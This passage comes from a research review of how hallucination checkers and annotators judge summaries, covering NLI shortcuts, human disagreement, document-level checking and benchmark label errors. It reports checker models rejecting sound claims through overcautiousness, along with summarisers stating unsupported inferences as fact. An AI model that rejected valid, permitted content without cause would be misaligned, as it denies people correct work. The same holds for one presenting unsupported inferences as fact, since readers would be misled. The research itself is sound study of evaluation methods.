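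The attempt to fix this is more relevant to false alarms. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT then scored close to 100% on HANS. They also tried leaving out some sentence types, including the valid step from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained invalid steps from passive sentences, such as concluding that the authors had supported the tourists. BERT's accuracy on the valid steps fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because it had learned to reject anything that resembled the invalid ones. Training a checker to catch more errors can therefore make it reject valid inferences that it used to accept.

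These scores are for small models from 2019 and earlier. They are a reason to test a current judge model for the same faults, but not evidence that it has them.

### When people disagree about the answer

Even without shortcuts, a model can only be as consistent as the labels it is trained on. Most training pairs in SNLI and MNLI have a single label, the one the writer intended. For about a tenth of SNLI, four other workers also labeled each pair, and all five labels agreed for only 58% of those pairs. Agreement was lowest for neutral pairs.

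One explanation for disagreement between raters is carelessness, whose effects more labels would average out. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had an average of 39 judgments per pair. They fitted two models to most of the judgments, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted the judgments they had held back.

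If people agreed on an answer and differed only by random error, one curve would fit their ratings. For 20% of the pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally improved the predictions. Raters split, for instance, over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. If a checker flags a claim like this, one group of readers will consider the flag a false alarm and the other will consider it correct. An average score would hide the split, because a middling score could mean either that everyone is unsure or that two groups are confident of opposite answers.

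People disagreed more when they had more context. In a second experiment, they judged a possible inference from a single word, a sentence or a paragraph, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts may explain part of the rise, and the evidence that raters split into distinct groups was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences. Still, showing judges the full source may not make them agree.

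Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied disagreement on a larger scale in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These pairs were unusually contested, and the changes amount to only 4% and 5% of the full sets the pairs came from.

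The original labels were wrong in both directions. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labels were "entailment", but 93 of the 100 new ones were "neutral". In another, a man sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. Most of the original labels were "neutral", but 94 of the 100 new ones were "entailment". A checker trained on errors like the first would miss unsupported claims, and errors like the second would lead it to flag supported ones.

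Nie and colleagues tested BERT and its successors and found that they were right about 90% of the time on the pairs annotators agreed on most, but only about half the time on the pairs annotators agreed on least. A check built on such a model would be least reliable for claims that fall between paraphrase and invention, where most disputed inferences lie.

The more recent *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement. Five people relabeled each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral, and the new majority label was entailment for 31 of them (14%). That isn't an estimate for SNLI as a whole, because the researchers chose pairs whose labels were likely to change when a photo replaced the caption. Replacing the caption with a photo didn't clearly reduce disagreement overall. The people who disagreed weren't especially unsure, either. On text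 pairs that split them three to two, they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs.

Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 recent open models that handle both text and images. Two of them matched the human majority on more than 90% of the text pairs, but a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored about 85%. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's uncertainty, so a middling score from one of them doesn't reliably indicate that readers would disagree. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and stronger judge models may do better.

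### From sentence pairs to documents

SNLI premises average 14 words and MNLI premises 22, but a source-grounding check may have to compare a claim with a report of several thousand words. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) found that scoring against the whole document gave most faithful summary sentences an entailment score near zero, so a checker with any ordinary threshold would wrongly flag them. They blame the irrelevant text in a long premise. They also split long documents into chunks and averaged the scores, which may have contributed. If only one chunk in four supports a claim, the average can't rise much above 0.25.

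Long texts can also cause misses, so Laban and colleagues designed SummaC to compare smaller pieces. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, for which guessing scores 50%. A model trained on MNLI scored 56% when comparing whole texts, 70% when comparing single sentences, and 71% when comparing each summary sentence with blocks of two source sentences.

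Much of this gain depended on the model. When Laban and colleagues added VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia sentences, to the training data, the model scored 72% with both whole texts and single sentences. Small premises therefore seem to compensate for a weakness in the model, so a model without that weakness may not need them.

They also put synthesis at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used shared words to estimate that 18% to 48% of summary sentences in four collections combine material from more than one source sentence. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences didn't fit within a window of five sentences. Laban and colleagues had warned that their method might fail on such summaries.

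The clinic shows how. Take the claim "Within six years of opening, the clinic had treated 1,200 patients". It must be true if the source is, because December 2024 is less than six years after March 2019. But, like the pandemic claim, it needs both sentences about the clinic. An NLI model might give these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Premise | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
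| The sentence with the opening date | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The sentence with the patient total | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Both sentences | 0.94 | 0.05 |

A check that scores one sentence at a time takes the higher of 0.05 and 0.20 and flags a valid deduction. A second version of SummaC uses the whole distribution of scores instead of only the highest, but the distribution doesn't include the content of the sentences, so it can't combine the date and the total. Scoring blocks of two sentences would work here if both sentences fell into the same block, but SummaC would separate them if they were the second and third sentences of a report.

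Zhang and colleagues' system, InFusE, ranks the source sentences by how well each matches the claim and adds them to the premise one by one, starting with the best match. It stops when another sentence no longer lowers the probability of "neutral", and keeps the entailment score from before that sentence was added. In the clinic example, it would start with the patient total and then add the opening date. The neutral probability would drop from 0.78 to 0.05, and the claim would pass with an entailment score of 0.94.

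This could still fail in a longer report. The opening date scores only 0.05 by itself, so a sentence about the clinic's car park might rank above it. If adding that sentence raised the neutral probability to 0.80, InFusE would stop before it reached the date and keep the score of 0.20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can stop too early.

They also tried splitting long summary sentences into shorter claims. This helps when a sentence only joins facts. For example, "The clinic opened in March 2019 and had treated 1,200 patients by December 2024" splits into two claims, each with its own supporting sentence. The six-year claim can't be split this way because the period depends on both dates. A method can therefore improve at checking combined facts without improving at recognising deductions.

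Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on seven groups of summaries by AUC, where 50% is chance. Whole-document scoring averaged 59%, SummaC's simpler version 64%, and InFusE 66% with or without splitting. No method scored above 53% on summaries that each covered several news articles, the group closest to synthesis across sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to repetition among the articles. The sentences that InFusE wrongly scored near 1 usually differed from the source in only a few words or in word order, much like the sentences in HANS.

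## What readers find when they sort model summaries by hand

A checker's score doesn't show whether a flagged sentence was an invention or a sound inference. To find out, several research teams have had people read model summaries and sort whatever the source doesn't plainly state. Their results differ a lot, partly because they studied different models and partly because they define hallucination differently.

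### Additions that turn out to be true

When early summarisation models added information that wasn't in a news article, much of it was correct. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 news summaries written by the language model BART. They checked each one against the article and looked up online whatever the article didn't support.

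The article supported 1,921 of these items. Another 441 were missing from the article but true, 421 were missing and either false or impossible to confirm, and 55 distorted something the article did contain. So about half of the missing items (441 of 862) were true, whereas *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* had reported a 90% error rate two years earlier for additions to the same kind of article. Some of the gap comes from how the earlier study counted errors. Cao and colleagues point out that its annotators often marked an entire summary as hallucinated if it missed the point of the article, even if some of the names in it were right.

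The 441 true additions aren't all inferences. In one article, a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament, and BART's summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. His first name can't be inferred from the article, so BART must have learned it in training. Another article reports that Keira Knightley married in Mazan, Provence, and the summary says she married in France. That is the same step as from Baghdad to Iraq, which Zaenen and colleagues thought it pointless to forbid. Cao and colleagues call both additions "factual hallucinations" and don't count the two kinds separately.

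They also tested a crude check that flags any item that doesn't appear in the article. It was 93% accurate at finding unsupported items but only 81% accurate at finding false ones, because it flagged correct additions, such as Jean-Claude Juncker, along with false ones, such as "the Waverley cafe", BART's name for the Lindt Cafe in Sydney, where a gunman had held hostages. Their own classifier was 91% accurate at finding false items. It used the probability a language model assigned to each item with and without the article, and false items tended to be improbable in both cases.

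### Reading between the lines of a conversation

BART added names and places. Later models also draw conclusions about people. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives the example of a conversation in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, and they argue over which of them can pick him up from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son".

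Neither speaker says that Johnny is their son. He could be a nephew, or Betsy's child from an earlier relationship, but most people who read the conversation would assume he was their son. Ferracane and colleagues call this a *circumstantial inference*, meaning that the conversation supports the claim indirectly but never states it. They defend such inferences with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Johnny's parents would have no reason to tell each other that he is their son, so the omission isn't evidence against it.

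The inference is harmless here because little depends on it and it is probably right. The same study includes a weaker inference about Peyton, who has been asking Cameron to bring a video game. Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter. Ferracane and colleagues find this plausible. But Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and GPT-4 inferred that those two were a couple with a child, so Peyton could just as well be Cameron's partner.

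The same kind of inference could be dangerous in medicine. Ferracane and colleagues describe a hypothetical summary in which a model infers that a patient has diabetes from the patient's conversation with a doctor about blood sugar. Doctors discuss blood sugar with many patients who don't have diabetes, and the next doctor to read the summary might treat the diagnosis as established.

Two professional fact-checkers with training in linguistics marked the unsupported parts of the summaries, and one of the researchers then sorted them by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one unsupported part. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca-13B, compared with 1% of BART's. Errors of logic fell from more than half of the older models' errors to 17% of the newer models'. So as models got better at reasoning, a larger share of what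 annotators flagged was reasoning that might be right.

It is impossible to say how much of it was right, because linguists made up many of the conversations, and details such as who Johnny's parents are can't be looked up. The fact-checkers' instructions told them not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences, which suggests that the 38% failed a fairly generous test. But the fact-checkers didn't apply the test consistently. They marked an error in a summary that said "Joe Biden" where the speaker had said only "Biden", even though his first name is common knowledge.

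The automatic checks did badly on these summaries. Both versions of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. The best method prompted ChatGPT separately for each type of error, then asked it to verify what it had found. It reached 70%, compared with 76% on the older models' summaries.

### Benign, questionable and unwanted

Joe Biden's first name turns up again in the instructions for FaithBench, a collection of hand-labelled summaries by ten models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. There it is a hallucination, but a *benign* one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, wanted labels that would separate additions readers welcome from those they don't, so they gave their 11 annotators three:

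| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports, so a reader would accept it | A university with students from 90 nations "has a diverse student body" |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all | A train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late was "almost 3 hours" late |
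| Unwanted | The source contradicts it, or it is neither supported, inferable nor true | A pizza that somebody ordered was "yummy" |

These definitions count some valid inferences as hallucinations, because a claim can be "clearly" a hallucination even when logical reasoning supports it. The benign label also covers claims with very different levels of support from the source. The source gives a good reason to call the university diverse. But the instructions also list "Overeating causes obesity" as a benign addition to a text that says only "I ate a lot for lunch". That claim may be true, but the text gives no reason to believe it.

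The distinction was also hard to apply. One source mentions the directors and screenplay of *Finding Dory*, and the annotators judged it benign to call it a film. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and more than two dozen other countries as of 22 February 2020. A summary refers to them as cases of "the disease", which the annotators labelled *unwanted* because the source never mentions a disease. Almost anybody reading the source's sentence today would know the cases were Covid-19.

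Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.75 when they looked only at clean and unwanted summaries, and 0.58 when they counted "questionable" as a separate class and treated benign additions as clean. These scores came after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

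Counting benign additions changes how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of the ten if only unwanted hallucinations count, with 49% of its summaries containing one. If every hallucination counts, the figure rises to 84% and it drops to joint seventh, because in 21% of its summaries the worst hallucination the annotators found was benign. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, then ranks first. A ranking that penalises all unsupported content can therefore place a model that adds less above one that makes fewer real mistakes.

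These percentages are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases, in which five popular detectors disagreed. That choice also explains much of the detectors' poor performance. With benign additions counted as clean, none had a balanced accuracy above 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports up to 84% with a newer way of prompting judge models. The source passages are also short. Half of them run from 106 to 380 words, which leaves little room for conclusions that draw on distant parts of a text.

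### VeriGray's definitions

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced FaithBench's grey labels, which they thought too vague to apply consistently, with definitions that use logic. Their dataset, VeriGray, has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. They reused FaithBench's longer passages and the summaries of them, discarded the old labels, and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

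In their notation, *s* is a sentence of the summary, *D* is the document and *E* is knowledge of the outside world. *E* excludes knowledge of the language, which they treat as part of reading any document. ⊨ means "logically implies", and ¬ means "not". The last column applies the definitions to the Leeds clinic.

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences | Clinic claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | 61% | It opened its doors in March 2019 |
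| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but *D* lacks such an equivalent | 13% | Three quarters of its patients came from the city |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do | 9% | It is in northern England |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | 15%, together with fabricated | It opened in 2021 |
| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict *s*, and *D* and *E* together do not imply it | (see above) | It has 40 staff, if that is untrue |

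The annotators followed a decision tree. They first asked whether the sentence stated a fact, which a sentence like "Would you like to learn more?" doesn't. If it did, they asked whether the document supported it explicitly or implicitly. If not, they checked whether the document ruled it out and searched the web for anything that would establish it. To label a sentence out-dependent, an annotator had to cite a reliable web page.

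Readers took a sentence with two meanings through the tree once for each meaning, and labeled it *ambiguous* if the results differed. One summary says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Fewer than 1% of sentences were ambiguous. Ambiguity may be more common in summaries of fiction, where Subbiah, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* that rewriting the ambiguous claims raised annotators' agreement about faithfulness by 21 percentage points.

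VeriGray gives a rough estimate of how much flagged content is legitimate. Even a check that made no mistakes would flag 37% of these sentences (13 + 9 + 15) if it accepted only explicit support, and about three fifths of those would be true, provided the document was. If it also accepted whatever the document implies, it would flag 24%, and somewhat over a third of those would be true.

The 13% overstates how much reasoning the summaries contained, because a sentence that only says less than the document can also be implicitly supported. But some of these sentences are real synthesis. One document says that Eugene won the right to host an athletics championship, and mentions that Osaka was awarded the 2007 event without a bidding process. The summary concludes that this was not the first time. Another summary combines facts wrongly. The field in a golf event equalled a record with five holes-in-one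 in a day, two of them by Camilo Villegas, but the summary says that his two tied the record. A check needs to accept the first sentence and reject the second, though both combine details from different parts of the source.

### Where the definitions leak

The out-dependent label covers more than inferences from the document. In Ding and colleagues' example, the document states that Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket can infer this from the document. But the definition also covers claims that can be established from outside knowledge alone, which NIST's rule excluded. The clinic's staff figure would count as out-dependent if it were correct. The 9% therefore includes recalled facts as well as inferences, as do the true additions in Cao and colleagues'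 study.

The fabricated label has the opposite problem. The Leeds clinic probably treated patients during the pandemic, but *D* and *E* don't strictly imply it, so an annotator who applied the definition literally would have to call it fabricated. The same goes for "their son". VeriGray has no category for a justified inference that could be wrong. Ferracane and colleagues found that such inferences were the most common kind of error in newer models, and some of the 15% may be inferences of this kind.

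Ding and colleagues give two cases where they think FaithBench's annotators went wrong, and only the first is convincing. In that case, the document says it is the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary dates the shortlist to 2014. All the annotators called this consistent, although working out the year requires knowing when the prize began. In the second case, the document says Turkey "insists" a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary says the jet ignored warnings to leave *Syrian* airspace. The annotators all called this unwanted, while Ding and colleagues consider the document ambiguous. The original label seems better, since Turkey would have little reason to complain that a jet had refused to leave another country's airspace.

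### Which sound sentences the checkers flagged

Ding and colleagues tested checkers on the sentences that were clearly supported or clearly unfaithful, leaving out the disputed ones. All rows of the table except the last give results for an earlier version of their labels. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful. The false-alarm column is calculated from their reported balanced accuracy and recall.

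| Checker | Unfaithful sentences caught (recall) | Precision | Supported sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 87% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 64% | 7% |
| InFusE | 38% | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 59% | 7% |
| GPT-5, updated labels | 71% | 70% | 6% |

InFusE, the NLI method that adds source sentences to the premise one by one, flagged a larger share of the supported sentences than of the unfaithful ones. The judge models were far more selective.

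GPT-5's scores rose by more than ten points after Ding and colleagues updated the human labels, so label quality matters about as much as the choice between good judges. The updated labels may also slightly favour GPT-5, because it was one of five judge models used to find mistakes. Outside the disputed classes, annotators reviewed any label that differed from at least one of the five models' judgments. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't one of the five and did slightly better than GPT-5 on the earlier labels, so any such advantage can't explain much of GPT-5's performance.

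These scores can't show whether GPT-5's false alarms fell mainly on inferences, because they merge explicit and implicit support. Six per cent of the supported sentences is about 4.4% of all sentences, and implicitly supported sentences make up 13%. If every false alarm fell on one of those, GPT-5 would have flagged about a third of them:

$$\frac{0.06 \times (61 + 13)}{13} \approx 0.34$$

It would have flagged only 6% of them if the false alarms were spread evenly, and none if the false alarms all fell on paraphrases. Ding and colleagues break the errors down by label for a version of GPT-5 that also received excerpts from web pages the annotators had consulted, but an ordinary check doesn't have those excerpts.

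The test also leaves out the sentences on which strict and lenient checks differ most. The prompt let judges say that a sentence needed outside knowledge, but they were poor at recognising such sentences. Much of what the better models added came from outside knowledge. On the earlier labels, about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, while 15% were out-dependent or ambiguous, nearly all of them out-dependent. A check that flagged everything the document didn't imply would have flagged more than twice as many of these sentences as unfaithful ones.

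### What doctors and reporters count as an error

People also flag other people's inferences. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five family doctors listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes on each. BART-based models had written four of the notes and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, but the evaluators didn't know this. They found an average of 3.9 incorrect statements in the models' notes and 1.3 in the consulting doctors' notes.

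A lead clinician then reviewed two of the doctors' notes. One described a patient's vomiting as "mainly bilious", a word the patient hadn't used. The lead clinician agreed that this was an error, but thought the doctor had probably written it out of habit, since clinicians by convention use the word for vomit with no worrying signs. He found nothing wrong in the other note. The conditions that trained evaluators had marked as incorrect were ones the doctor had inferred, using professional judgment, from what the patient said. Two notes are a tiny sample, but agreement on the number of incorrect statements was modest across the whole study, with an alpha of 0.54.

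Ehud Reiter, one of the study's authors, mentions such inferences in a blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, and asks whether a statement that is likely but not guaranteed to be true should count as a hallucination. A reader's comment under the post describes a "blurred line" between hallucination and the common-sense inferences that any meaningful statement depends on, such as that a patient has one heart. In another of the comment's examples, a summary can safely say that a patient depends on insulin if the source mentions type 1 diabetes, but not if it mentions type 2, because many people with type 2 don't need insulin. A judge without medical knowledge would have no reason to treat the two differently.

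Reiter's main complaint is that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how much harm an error does. Wrongly writing that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, while writing it about the patient's wife probably wouldn't. He would also call a true statement a hallucination if it misleads. For example, a basketball report says that Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas played for the other team, but he did score 15, so a check that tests each claim separately would pass both.

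Journalists have reason to be stricter about interpretation. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM on up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations. A few were made-up quotations, but most were unsupported interpretations or opinions presented without attribution, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers stated as fact.

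Some of those interpretations might pass under a looser standard. One answer said that an article was "written for a general audience", a reasonable inference about a newspaper article even if the article doesn't say so. The lost attributions are harder to excuse, because a reporter needs to know who made a claim to judge it. Yet VeriGray's annotation rules allow a summary to state the content of a quotation as fact if the document names its source. The senator's opinion would therefore count as supported under VeriGray's rules but as a hallucination under those of Hagar and colleagues. The 30% rate is only a rough guide, because one person labelled all 40 answers and they covered a single topic, but the disagreement over attribution doesn't depend on the sample size.

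### True, but against instructions

Even a true addition can be a fault if the instructions rule it out. The prompt behind the summaries in FaithBench and VeriGray tells the model to stick to answers "provided solely by the text in the passage". A model that then supplies Joe Biden's first name is correct, but taken literally, the instruction forbids this. *RAGTruth* (2024) labels information that may be true but isn't in the reference as a hallucination, because applications that answer from documents usually tell the model not to add facts of its own. It also gives such passages a separate tag, *implicit_true*, so that anyone with a more lenient application can leave them out.

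Ferracane and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for a summary of the dialogue, with no such restriction, so "their son" didn't violate the prompt. BART had no instructions, and it had learned from summaries written by people, who often included facts that weren't in the article.

An instruction to use only the source rules out outside facts but still allows reasoning from the source, such as the arithmetic about the clinic's patients. So it could justify flagging the 9% of VeriGray's sentences that needed outside knowledge, but not the 13% that the document implied.

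## How well checkers handle claims that need several steps

When a checker flags a valid deduction, either its standard excludes deductions or the checker failed to identify this one as valid. A more capable model would fix only the second problem.

A checker's verdict alone often doesn't show why it rejected a claim. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give an example in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* The source puts the boiling point of water at 212F, and the claim is that water boils at 100C, which is the same temperature. MiniCheck, a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters, rejects the claim without giving reasons. It may have been unable to convert the units, or it may have accepted only a literal "100C" in the source.

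A checker's written reasoning can show whether it rejected a claim because its standard rules out inference or because it made a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a correct claim about a malaria vaccine trial that GPT-4o rejected. Five of the 14 vaccinated volunteers became infected, as did all six who received a placebo, so the infection rates differed by 1 − 5/14, or 0.643, as the claim said. GPT-4o's standard allowed arithmetic, since it attempted this calculation, but it counted only 13 vaccinated volunteers, got 0.615 and called the claim unsupported.

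Rao and Callison-Burch found both reasoning mistakes and excessive caution in a single model. They trained a very small checker, with 1 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning, and then sorted its errors. On mathematical claims, 43% of the errors were calculation mistakes, 23% were failures to combine information from several sentences, and 25% came from what they call overcautiousness, rejecting a claim unless the source spells out every part of it. On scientific claims, overcautiousness was the most common error, at 41%. For example, the checker rejected a sound claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. A larger model would probably make fewer calculation mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily be less cautious.

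### Correcting the answer key

A count of false alarms is reliable only if the labels are correct. Seo and colleagues tested the labels on 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item consists of a document and a statement to check. They had already removed statements that copied the document and statements that nobody could check in isolation, such as "The band will be inducted anyway."

Four language models judged every item. If a model disagreed with the human label, another language model checked whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers then reviewed each item where the dissenting model's reasoning passed all three tests. Of the 344 items they reviewed, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the full set) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The models were wrong about the other 68.

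The researchers sorted the ambiguous items into four main kinds.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The document discusses a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 30% | A company says its tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologised |
| Knowledge | 20% | A table of a language's consonants includes the phonetic symbol ɲ, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ |
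| Numerical | 10% | An average weight of 197.9 pounds becomes "around 198 pounds" |

The contextual and knowledge items make up well over half of the total. Their labels mostly depend on how much a reader may infer from the document or add to it, so a checker could follow every step correctly and still give a different answer from the label.

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous items in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, in ClearFacts. Many of the corrections changed a claim's label from unsupported to supported. In AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, supported items rose from 47 to 62 and unsupported items fell from 47 to 21, so about a third of the summaries that the original annotators had rejected were sound. In ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, supported items rose from 50 to 57 and unsupported items fell from 50 to 29. Under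 the old labels, checkers scored higher for rejecting these sound claims than for accepting them.

The direction of the corrections may partly reflect how the researchers chose items for review. They saw only items where a language model had disputed the label, and the models were instructed to accept anything the document "strongly implied". Models following that rule would dispute an "unsupported" label more readily than a "supported" one, so the review was better at finding labels that were too strict than labels that were too lenient.

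Cleaning the data also changed the ranking of the nine checkers that Seo and colleagues compared. MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 rose from third to second. MiniCheck scored highest on GrayFacts, which kept the original labels, with 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1. This may mean that MiniCheck applies the annotators' stricter standard. But GrayFacts includes only items whose labels a language model had disagreed with, and this selection would lower the scores of similar language models.

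In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found signs of the same problem with a newer judge. They combined six datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words in models' answers, and asked GPT-5-mini to find those words. It missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages entirely. GPT-5.4 then sorted these and attributed 64% of them to labelling errors.

That category includes cases where annotators had marked a "modest inference" as a hallucination, but it also includes acceptable paraphrases, statements the source directly supports, and fragments that state no fact. The number of inferences among these roughly 1,600 passages is therefore unknown. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's sorting by hand, and since the same company made both models, they may also apply the same lenient standard of support.

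### Small checkers and longer deductions

Small checkers such as MiniCheck are popular because they take little compute to run on every sentence, which matters especially when a checker's verdicts serve as rewards in training. MiniCheck's training set has about 35,000 examples, some of which require evidence from several sentences.

Most of the usual tests don't show how well a checker has learned to combine evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch analysed nine datasets from LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection for testing checkers, and found that most items required only finding a passage that matched the claim. AggreFact-CNN was unusual in that about half its items required combining information. In every dataset, fewer than 1% of items needed step-by-step checking. The analysis excluded the roughly one-fifth of items on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, some of which may have been harder.

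Seo and colleagues therefore added two harder benchmarks. Checking a claim in Hover requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and checking one in CoverBench requires work such as reading financial tables. The scores below are macro F1 on the cleaned data, where random guessing would score about 50. "AggreFact" covers 11 datasets from the standard collection.

| Checker | AggreFact | CoverBench | Hover |
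|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 82.0 | 59.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI | 80.8 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| ClearCheck: the same model with multi-step examples added | 81.1 | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| o1, shown nine worked examples | 85.4 | 75.1 | 85.3 |

MiniCheck was only about three points behind o1 on AggreFact, but 16 points behind on CoverBench and 10 on Hover. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives scores up to six points higher, but the gaps on the two harder benchmarks are broadly similar.

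Seo and colleagues trained two versions of their own checker, ClearCheck, one only on ANLI, a collection of difficult NLI examples, and the other on ANLI plus 25,200 artificial multi-step examples. A language model made the multi-step examples by taking a fact from one Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs", asking a question about it ("What is a computer program?") and finding the answer in another article. It then wrote a statement that drew on both. For unsupported examples, the researchers removed one of the articles or had a detail changed.

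The extra examples raised the score by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on Hover. They may have taught the model to follow longer deductions or to count a conclusion drawn from two documents as supported, but these gains don't show which.

Macro F1 also hides whether a checker is too strict or too lenient. It averages two F1 scores, one for each label. Let *S* be the number of sound claims the checker passes, *U* the number of unsupported claims it flags, *a* its false alarms and *m* its misses:

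$$F_{\text{supported}} = \frac{2S}{2S + a + m} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{unsupported}} = \frac{2U}{2U + a + m}$$

Both formulas add false alarms and misses together, so a checker that made 50 more false alarms and 50 fewer misses would score almost the same.

For some checkers, Seo and colleagues report the two F1 scores separately. ClearFacts has about 900 supported and 690 unsupported claims, so both kinds of error can be calculated from those scores. The results are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

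| Checker | Sound claims flagged | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 193 (22%) | 104 (15%) |
| ANLI only, with written reasoning | 172 (19%) | 116 (17%) |
| ClearCheck, with written reasoning | 136 (15%) | 118 (17%) |
| ANLI only, verdict alone | 159 (18%) | 137 (20%) |
| ClearCheck, verdict alone | 146 (16%) | 109 (16%) |

MiniCheck made nearly twice as many false alarms as misses. Among the versions that wrote out their reasoning, training on multi-step examples cut false alarms by about a fifth and left misses almost unchanged. Among those that gave only a verdict, most of the improvement was in misses. Multi-step training can therefore make a checker accept more sound claims, but sometimes its main effect is to catch more unsupported ones.

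These counts cover all 14 benchmarks together, and the paper doesn't report them separately for CoverBench or Hover. As with VeriGray's results for GPT-5, it's impossible to tell how many of the false alarms involved deductions.

OpenAI's o1 scored 81.9 on CoverBench with a simple prompt but 78.5 with a prompt that included nine worked examples, although the second prompt improved its AggreFact score from 85.4 to 90.9. OpenAI's o3-mini showed the same pattern. The prompt with examples also had stricter rules, with instructions to reject a statement if any information in it was missing from the document. Capable models may have rejected deductions they could follow because the document didn't state them. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that nine examples couldn't cover CoverBench's varied formats. Some other models did improve on CoverBench with the examples.

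### Letting the judge reason first

A cleaner test for inability keeps the model and its instructions the same but lets the model reason before it answers. If false alarms fall, the instructions can't have been their only cause.

Huang and Lane tested several models as judges. On answers in which people had marked no hallucinations, the small model Qwen3-4B scored an average of 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Under the usual convention, an answer scores 1 if the judge leaves it unmarked and 0 otherwise. If these scores follow that convention, Qwen wrongly marked something in 87% of the answers without reasoning and in 33% with it.

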